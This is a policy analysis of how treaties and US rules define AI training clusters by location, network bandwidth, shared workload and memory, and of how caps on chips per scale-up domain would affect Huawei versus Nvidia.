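| Executive Order 14110 | One data centre, and | over 100 Gbit/s | – | 10²⁰ operations per second (about 101,000 H100s) | Report to the government |
| Commerce proposal, 2024 | – | Over 300 Gbit/s | – | More than 10²⁰ operations per second | Report every quarter |
| Draft agreement | Same location, or | over 25 Gbit/s between servers, or | a shared workload | More than 16 H100s in capacity or memory | Register and accept monitoring |

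The executive order required a cluster to meet every condition, so a run split between two data centres used two clusters, however fast the link between them. The draft agreement counts hardware as a cluster if it meets any one condition. Its size threshold is about 6,300 times lower, because the agreement is meant to prevent large training runs outside monitored facilities. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations, the level above which a run needs approval, and two years to reach the banned level.

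None of the three texts fully specifies its bandwidth figure. The Swiss supercomputer that trained Apertus illustrates the ambiguity, although the training run used far too few chips to reach 10²⁰ operations per second. The machine has four GPUs in each server and 200 Gbit/s of scale-out bandwidth per GPU. Its network is above the order's threshold and below the Commerce Department's if bandwidth is counted per GPU, but above both if it is counted per server, at 800 Gbit/s.

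Scher and colleagues specify a sum of the bandwidth between servers, but not how many servers to include in it. If the sum covers a whole group, it grows with every added server, and about 80 homes with average American download speeds would together exceed their level of 25 Gbit/s. They chose that level because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so they probably meant the bandwidth of each server. A final text would need to state this.

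The American texts also did not specify the number format. An H100 performs twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so 10²⁰ operations per second could mean 101,000 chips or about half as many. The draft agreement avoids this by fixing the capacity of an H100 at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. It also includes an alternative score that accounts for the number of bits, as the US export rules do.

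### Definitions by capability, power and model

Some texts written for other purposes use none of these criteria. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14141* (2025), on building AI infrastructure, defines a "frontier AI data center" as one that could develop a state-of-the-art model "within a reasonable time frame". This definition doesn't go out of date as chips improve, but it includes no quantity that an inspector could measure.

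A July 2025 order on data centre permits (Federal Register, 2025) measures facilities by electricity instead. It applies to those that need more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI "inference, training, simulation, or synthetic data generation". Ignoring the power for cooling the building, 100 megawatts would run about 730 of Nvidia's GB200 racks, with a combined capacity of 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations per second. That is close to the capacity at which the 2023 order required a report. An inspector can read an electricity meter without entering the computer hall, but the meter does not show whether the site is used alone or with others.

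Laws that regulate models can avoid defining a cluster. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the European Union's AI Act, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53, with a threshold of 10²⁶. Both count the computation used to train a model, wherever the chips were. In effect, they use the job criterion, and they rely on developers to report the total honestly.

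### Hard cases

The table applies each criterion to six cases. The network column assumes a threshold of 25 Gbit/s for each server.

| Case | One place? | One network? | One training job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two buildings on one campus | Yes, if "site" means the campus | Yes, if a fast line joins them | Only if they train the same model |
| One run across several data centres | No | Depends on the lines between them | Yes |
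| One building rented to many customers | Yes | Usually | No |
| Separate sites that exchange updates daily | No | No | Yes |
| Rollout machines that only generate text | Only if they are beside the trainer | Depends on their lines to the trainer | Yes, if generating answers counts as training |
| A supernode used only for inference | Yes | Yes | No |

A good definition of a site is enough to decide what counts as one campus. *Executive Order 14141* describes a data centre as "one or more permanent or semi-permanent structures" or "a dedicated space within such structure". Under this definition, a data centre can be two neighbouring buildings or a single rented hall.

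Under the draft agreement, three customers with one eight-GPU H100 server each form a covered cluster if their servers are in the same building. How much this matters depends on what the rule uses the definition for. It is tolerable for a register, since the building's operator could file a single entry. Under a cap on cluster size, one customer's purchase could put all the others over the limit. The Commerce Department placed the duty to report on whoever acquires or possesses the cluster, which would usually mean counting customers separately if they own their machines, but not if they rent them from the same company.

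Scher and colleagues count the CloudMatrix 384 supernode as a cluster however its owner uses it, and rely on monitoring to determine whether it is used for training or inference. Their draft lets the treaty's technical body restrict "the bandwidth and latency between different chips" to separate permitted inference from prohibited training. The body could therefore allow a large inference machine to operate only if it meets a boundary cap.

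Counting rollout machines, which generate training text during reinforcement learning, could make a run's cluster about five times as large. Scher and colleagues include reinforcement learning in their definition of a training run, and rollout machines share a workload with the trainer in the ordinary sense. But if every machine that generates training text counted, a developer's cluster might include the machines of a company that once sold it synthetic data. A narrower test would count a machine only if it receives new weights from the trainer during the run. Inspectors could check for these transfers if they had access to the weights or the transfer records.

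### One run across several data centres

Training methods that need little communication between sites make this case a practical problem for lawyers as well as engineers. Google DeepMind's run across four US regions used links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, below the threshold in all three texts. At 16 bits each, the weights of a 480-billion-parameter model take up about 960 gigabytes. Sending them once a day takes an average of 89 Mbit/s, which is about 1/280 of the draft agreement's threshold and within the range of home broadband. A network threshold low enough to include such sites would also include ordinary households, so only the job criterion can count those sites as one cluster.

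Faster lines create the opposite problem. The routing systems that Microsoft uses carry 51.2 terabits per second, about 170 times the Commerce Department's figure. If long-distance lines count as "data center networking" and the figure applies to a whole line, transitive connection could make all of a large company's data centres one cluster. Under a reporting rule, the company would then file one long report instead of many short ones. A cap with the same wording could forbid the company's entire network, even if no two sites had ever worked on the same model.

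A run across several sites may also have no single owner. The Commerce proposal applied to American companies, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. If an American company and a foreign one each supplied half the chips from its own country, the rule would cover only the American half. The proposal partly made up for this by separately requiring reports of any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of how many sites it used. But a run like Covenant-72B has many participants, and it is unclear which of them would be "conducting" it.

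The draft agreement would also be hard to apply to Covenant-72B. Training it took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, and the draft permits runs of that size only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present at "the training facility". Covenant-72B had no single facility, so the drafters would have to decide whether inspectors must visit every site and what happens when a new site joins partway through the run.

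### Why memory belongs in the definition

The American texts measured a cluster only by how fast it computes. Two clusters can be equally fast even though one has much more memory and can hold a much larger model. Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, calculates that a cluster slightly slower than 16 H100s can have more than three times their memory.

Memory matters most when sites are loosely connected, because each DiLoCo site normally holds the whole model. If a site has too little memory for that, the developer has to split each copy across slow links or train a smaller model on more text than is efficient, which gives a worse result for the same computation.

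Rahman therefore recommends that a cluster count as covered if it exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory. Sixteen H100s with 80 gigabytes each have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to train a model with 80 billion parameters at the 16 bytes per parameter used earlier. Rahman's own estimate is 91 billion, compared with 240 billion under a limit on speed alone.

The memory threshold would raise the cost of an undeclared run of 10²⁵ operations by about 50%, according to Rahman. The developer would also need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. The added cost would not stop a wealthy developer. The larger number of sites probably matters more, because it gives investigators more to find. Rahman rates the measure as moderately effective against both states and private groups.

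These estimates come from a simulator that Rahman fitted to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas, but some of the runs it models have 250 times as many replicas. The direction of the effect is easy to defend, since less memory per site leaves fewer options, but the 50% figure could be far off.

Rahman also expects little burden on ordinary users, because a standard eight-GPU server has 640 gigabytes of memory. That figure is correct for H100 servers, but a server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200s has about 1,440 gigabytes, which exceeds the memory threshold. Such a server would also exceed the speed threshold, since it is about as fast as 20 H100s. Every participant in Covenant-72B needed at least eight B200s and so would have had to register. Five of AMD's MI355X chips, with about 280 gigabytes each, would also exceed the memory threshold.

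A threshold fixed in gigabytes becomes stricter as chips gain memory, and governments would have to decide whether they want that. Under the draft agreement, the head of the technical body could immediately change the size that defines a covered cluster if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it, and the United States and China would each have a veto on the council.

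In May 2026 Rahman described every cluster threshold proposed or enacted so far, including the one in the draft agreement, as based only on computing capacity. The agreement's definition now includes the 1,280-gigabyte memory condition, so Scher and colleagues have apparently adopted the idea. But the agreement's article on moving chips into declared facilities still summarises the definition by computing capacity alone. A final treaty would have to fix that, or a government could argue that a cluster with a lot of memory but modest speed need not be in a declared facility.

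### Combining the criteria

A definition that combines location, network and job handles the hard cases better than any one criterion. The location and network criteria miss sites that rarely exchange updates, and the job criterion misses a large machine that is serving users today but could start training tomorrow. Scher and colleagues cover both cases by making any one condition sufficient.

The main objection to the job criterion is that it requires access to schedulers and logs. The cluster's operator controls these records and could alter them. The records may also reveal trade secrets, and in a rented data centre they belong partly to customers who are not under suspicion. A definition that depends on logs therefore protects privacy less than limits on wiring do.

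The draft agreement offers some ways to check records at declared facilities. Operators would declare what their chips are doing, and inspectors could rerun some of the work to see whether the results match. Inspectors could also compare the declarations with measurements of power, heat and network traffic. More sensitive facilities could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. These measures don't help with undeclared sites.

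The job criterion can be useful even without routine access to logs. If a whistleblower or a purchase record exposes several small sites that train one model, the criterion makes their joint training a violation. But Rahman warns that a regulator who finds one site may be unable to prove that it belongs to a larger run. The regulator would not need that proof for a site that exceeds 16 H100s in speed or memory, because failing to register it would already be a violation.

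Different criteria would be reasonable for different duties. A shared location or network can determine who has to register, since anyone included by mistake faces only paperwork and monitoring. The draft agreement's register would list the location, type and number of chips and their interconnects, with updates at least every 90 days. A cap on linked chips should apply only to chips on one network above a stated speed, so that chips used by unrelated customers in the same building are not counted together. Limits on total training computation should count a run's computation at every site. Inspectors could check the cap against the registered interconnects, but they would need logs, reruns or witnesses to add up the computation of a run divided among several sites.

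## Whether limits fall harder on a country with more but weaker chips

A cap on linked chips could be precisely drafted and still cost China more than the United States. A limit of 72 chips per domain would leave Nvidia's NVL72 untouched but exclude four-fifths of the chips in Huawei's CloudMatrix 384. The argument that such limits fall harder on China has three steps:

1. Chinese manufacturers make up for weaker chips by using more of them.
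2. The extra chips make up for the weakness only if fast links join them.
3. A cap on linked chips therefore takes away China's substitute for better chips.

There is good evidence that Chinese companies use more chips to make up for weaker ones, but much less evidence that the extra chips have to share one scale-up domain. The size of the burden, and even which country bears it, also depends on the unit used to define the cap.

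### Quantity in place of quality

Huawei's leaders present supernodes as a response to restricted chip manufacturing. In his 2025 speech, Xu repeated his forecast that mainland China would lag in manufacturing processes "for a relatively long time". In a release on a speech by its rotating chairman, David Wang, Huawei (2026) said it was seeking its advantage in systems and architecture.

Other Chinese companies are doing the same. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) reports that almost every major computing vendor at the July 2026 World AI Conference, including Lenovo and Sugon, showed supernodes. *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, cites unnamed analysts who consider efficient links among many processors increasingly important.

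American analysts mostly agree that more chips can make up for weaker ones, at least on paper. Patel and colleagues write that having five times as many chips "more than offsets" each chip having a third of the performance. In a review of the CloudMatrix, Forrester argues that Huawei turned a weakness into "dominance", but it understates the weakness. It puts the Ascend 910C's performance 33% below that of Nvidia's Blackwell, when the chip has only about 31% of Blackwell's speed.

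Epoch AI is more cautious. It thinks Huawei competes best on large systems, but finds too little evidence from real workloads that these systems make up for their weaker chips. Software is one obstacle. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips and could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia.

Huawei's own comparison shows how many weaker chips it takes to replace stronger ones. Xu claimed that a full Atlas 950 would have 6.7 times the compute of Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack and 56.8 times as many chips. He counted each of the rack's 144 dies as a chip. If each of its 72 GPUs is counted as one chip instead, the ratio is about 114 to one.

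### Four caps on the same two machines

Tom's Hardware lists 180 PFLOPS in BF16 for the NVL72's 72 chips and 300 PFLOPS for the CloudMatrix's 384, so one Nvidia GPU is as fast as 3.2 Ascend 910Cs. Each cap below is set exactly at the level of one of the two machines, so only the other has to change to comply.

| Cap | Nvidia NVL72 | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72 chips, 180 PFLOPS | 384 chips, 300 PFLOPS |
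| 72 chips per domain | No change | 72 chips, 56 PFLOPS |
| 180 PFLOPS per domain | No change | 230 chips, 180 PFLOPS |
| 64.8 TB/s of aggregate bandwidth | No change | 185 chips, 145 PFLOPS |
| 0.35 TB/s of link bandwidth per chip | Links 61% slower | No change |

A cap on the number of chips in a domain is the worst for Huawei. It leaves Huawei's domain with less than a third of the compute of Nvidia's. Lowering the cap doesn't change that ratio, because both domains would still have the same number of chips and Huawei's chips are slower. A cap on compute makes the two domains equal, and a cap on aggregate bandwidth leaves Huawei about a fifth behind. Only a cap on each chip's links would restrict Nvidia without restricting Huawei.

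These results hold despite the uncertainty about Huawei's bandwidth. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* gives 784 GB/s per chip, which appears to count both directions. At half that, 392 GB/s, Huawei would reach about 129 PFLOPS under the cap on aggregate bandwidth, and Nvidia would have to slow its links by 56%.

Huawei trails Nvidia by less in memory than in compute. With 128 gigabytes each, 72 Ascend 910Cs have 9.2 terabytes of memory, compared with 13.8 for Nvidia's NVL72 rack. At 16 bytes per parameter, 9.2 terabytes is enough to train a model with about 580 billion parameters, compared with 860 billion on the NVL72.

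### The same caps on newer machines

The newer machines have to be compared in FP8 because Huawei gives their compute in that format. NVIDIA's product page lists 1,260 PFLOPS for training on a Vera Rubin NVL72. Huawei promises 1 PFLOPS for each Ascend 950 and 2 for each Ascend 960.

Nvidia publishes two different bandwidth figures. Its product page lists 3 TB/s per GPU, or 1.5 TB/s one-way, while its datasheet lists 260 TB/s for the rack, or 1.8 TB/s one-way per GPU. The ranges below cover both. The 2027 column still uses Vera Rubin because Nvidia's larger successors are reportedly late.

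| Cap | 2025: CloudMatrix 384 and GB200 | 2026: Atlas 950 and Vera Rubin | 2027: Atlas 960E and Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's number of chips | Huawei's domain has 31% of Nvidia's compute | 6% | 11% |
| Nvidia's compute | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nvidia's aggregate bandwidth | 80% | 9–10% | 16–19% |
| Huawei's link bandwidth per chip | Nvidia slows its links by 61% | 33–44% | 27–39% |

Caps on the number of chips and on aggregate bandwidth both become much harsher for Huawei in 2026. The bandwidth cap affected Nvidia's and Huawei's 2025 machines almost equally. Nvidia then made each GPU about 3.5 times as fast but at most doubled its link bandwidth, while Huawei raised its chips' bandwidth 2.5-fold but used less silicon for computing. Epoch AI says Huawei shrank each of the chip's two logic dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably to get more working dies from each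 wafer.

Under the cap on compute, Huawei could link up to 1,260 Ascend 950s, more than the 1,024 in the machine it exhibited. But the result depends on the number format. Nvidia lists 288 PFLOPS in BF16 for the same rack. If the Ascend 950 is half as fast in BF16 as in FP8, a common ratio, a cap written in BF16 would allow Huawei only 576 chips.

By 2028, a cap on link bandwidth per chip might come to restrict Huawei more than Nvidia. Xu announced 4 TB/s for that year's Ascend 970, or about 2 TB/s one-way. Epoch AI expects 1.8 TB/s for Nvidia's NVL576 in the same year, though Nvidia's next chip generation, Feynman, could be faster.

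The chip counts probably overstate what Huawei would lose. Epoch AI says the full Atlas 950 supernode has eight groups of 1,024 chips, each made up of 16 racks of 64. Chips in different groups share links that may be congested, so unlike the GPUs in an NVL72, they can't all exchange data at their full rate. Huawei has not published the system's bisection bandwidth. If the links between distant chips are slow, splitting the supernode into smaller domains would reduce performance less than the chip counts suggest.

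### Training across several smaller domains

Huawei's customers could keep all their chips under a cap of 72 per domain. They could divide a CloudMatrix into five domains of 72 and one of 24, then connect these over the scale-out network. All 300 PFLOPS would still be available for one training run, though some of the data would travel more slowly.

Slow links also hold back weaker chips less, because weaker chips produce less traffic per second. In the earlier example of expert parallelism, an Nvidia GPU had to send nearly six times what its scale-out connection can carry. At the same 40% utilisation, an Ascend 910C would have to send about 90 GB/s, less than twice what its 50 GB/s connection can carry.

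The loss might therefore be modest. In simulations by Arfeen and colleagues, a run on 32,000 GPUs took about 28% longer in domains of eight than in domains of 32. Going from 384 chips to 72 could slow training by less than that. However, small domains slow training more in larger clusters, and Huawei needs about three times as many chips for the same run. The loss might be larger for inference, because Huawei's 160-chip group for DeepSeek-R1 would no longer fit in one domain.

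Extra chips can make up for weak ones even when the chips are not all in the same scale-up domain, so a cap on domain size would only partly reduce China's ability to use more chips in place of better ones.

### Chip supply and power

China's shortage of chips probably restricts its training runs more than a cap on domain size would. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much compute.

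High-bandwidth memory is the main bottleneck. Huawei has relied on a stockpile of foreign memory that Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

The shortage also affects Huawei's plans for large systems. Xu announced a cluster of 64 full Atlas 950 supernodes for late 2026, with more than 520,000 Ascend 950DT chips in total. Epoch AI estimates production of that chip at about 320,000 for the whole year, enough for only 39 full supernodes.

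But a shortage of chips also makes a given loss of efficiency harder to offset. If a cap made every chip 20% less productive, each country would need 25% more chips to restore its output. For Huawei that would mean another 375,000 chips a year, more than its estimated production of the 950DT. American companies could more easily buy the extra chips, if they had enough electricity to run them.

Imports would reduce China's disadvantage. Under the licences Tang and Tran describe, Chinese companies could buy nearly one million H200s, which would provide more compute than Huawei's estimated 2026 production. Companies usually install H200s in servers of eight, which a cap of 72 chips would not affect.

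Power is less of a constraint for China. Tom's Hardware reports electricity prices as low as $56 per megawatt-hour in some Chinese regions in 2025. At that price, running a CloudMatrix at its full 559 kilowatts for a year costs about $270,000, or roughly $700 per chip. Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for an Ascend 950DT, so a year of electricity costs a few percent of the chip's price. Patel and colleagues write that since 2011 China has added as much generating capacity as the entire US grid has in total.

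### American domains are growing too

A domain-size cap of 72 would constrain Nvidia only if its domains grew beyond that size. Its planned Kyber rack would hold 144 GPUs, and the NVL576 would join eight racks, so both would be illegal under the cap.

These larger systems may arrive later than Nvidia planned. In July 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra had been delayed to 2028, and blamed a circuit board in the middle of the rack (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). It also expected the NVL576 to arrive late or in small numbers, and said that Nvidia had cancelled a two-rack alternative after customers objected (The News International, *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028*). Nvidia denied the delay and said its roadmap had not changed (TechNews, 2026, *SemiAnalysis 再爆 Kyber 延後，輝達否認*).

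If SemiAnalysis is right, a cap of 72 chips per scale-up domain would have little effect on Nvidia until 2028. The United States would then have reason to sign early, while China would have reason to wait.

The limits would also affect American companies other than Nvidia. Google's TPU 8t domain has 9,600 chips, and Amazon's Trainium3 domain has 144. Google would have to split each pod into at least 134 domains and redesign a network that passes data between neighbouring chips. A low cap on chips per domain would therefore favour Nvidia over both Huawei and Google, and American negotiators could face opposition at home.

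### Who makes the optical parts

One country could try to limit the other's scale-up domains by withholding components. Huawei looks more vulnerable because its supernodes depend on optical links. Copper can join only two of its cabinets, which together would hold 128 Ascend 950s and have about a tenth of the compute of a Vera Rubin rack.

But China has a strong position in the market for optical modules. InnoLight and Eoptolink, both Chinese, are among the largest makers and supply American data centres. Patel and colleagues count domestic networking production among China's strengths. The more than 1,000 supernodes in TechNode's report contain 6,912 modules each, so Huawei has already obtained about seven million.

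The United States and its allies have more influence over the parts inside the modules. American and Japanese companies, including Lumentum, Coherent and Mitsubishi Electric, make many of the fast lasers. The American companies Broadcom and Marvell are leading makers of the chips that clean up the signals. The CloudMatrix uses simpler modules without these chips, so withholding the chips would not stop Huawei from building it.

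Huawei is also trying to become independent in lasers. In a release on its new optical engine, Hi-ONE, Huawei (2026) says the part has a built-in light source, needs no signal-processing chip and uses technology Huawei developed itself. The release does not name the factories that make the lasers, so it is unclear how much a foreign restriction could still hurt Huawei.

China could retaliate. In February 2025 it began requiring export licences for indium phosphide, a material used in many of these lasers. A shortage of lasers or modules would affect Google's pods, the planned NVL576 and the scale-out networks between Nvidia's racks, but it would do little to the NVL72's internal links, which are copper.

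Switches are harder for either country to withhold, because Nvidia and Huawei design their own for their scale-up networks. But Huawei needs far more of them. Zuo and colleagues describe a CloudMatrix layout with 448 switch chips, more than one per accelerator, while an NVL72 has 18. If Huawei makes its switches and accelerators on the same production lines, limits on chipmaking equipment could restrict both.

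### Which units both governments could accept

A cap on chips per domain is the easiest limit to inspect, but China would find it the hardest to accept. The United States would be asking China to give up the large domains that Chinese companies built in response to American restrictions on advanced chips. Tang and Tran warn that each added condition on American chips can push China further towards its own. A one-sided treaty could have the same effect, or China could refuse to sign it. Separate ceilings for each country's chips, such as 72 Nvidia chips and 230 Ascend 910Cs, would be fairer, but governments would need to renegotiate them with every new generation of chips.

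A limit on link bandwidth per chip is the hardest for the United States to accept because, with current machines, a cap at Huawei's level would slow only Nvidia's links. An agreement on aggregate bandwidth might have looked fair in 2025, but a year later it would have left Huawei with a tenth of Nvidia's compute per domain.

A cap on compute per domain is fairer and stays fair as chips change, provided both countries agree on the number format. But it becomes more restrictive for whoever makes faster chips. With a limit of 180 PFLOPS in BF16, a Vera Rubin domain could contain only 45 GPUs.

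Memory limits can reintroduce the imbalance. The draft agreement sets its thresholds at the compute and memory of 16 H100s. Six GB200 GPUs provide 15 PFLOPS and stay below both thresholds, while ten Ascend 910Cs reach the memory threshold with only 7.8 PFLOPS.

A boundary cap could treat the two countries more evenly if every pod had the same compute. For a run of a given speed and batch size, each replica needs the same bandwidth to average its gradients, whichever company made the chips. Huawei could match the compute of 72 Nvidia GPUs by putting 230 Ascend 910Cs in a pod.

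The United States might still object to that arrangement. Those 230 chips would have 29 terabytes of memory, more than twice as much as an NVL72, so China could train larger models without splitting them between pods. Capping memory at the NVL72's level would remove that advantage, but it would reduce Huawei's pod to 108 chips and 84 PFLOPS, less than half the NVL72's compute.
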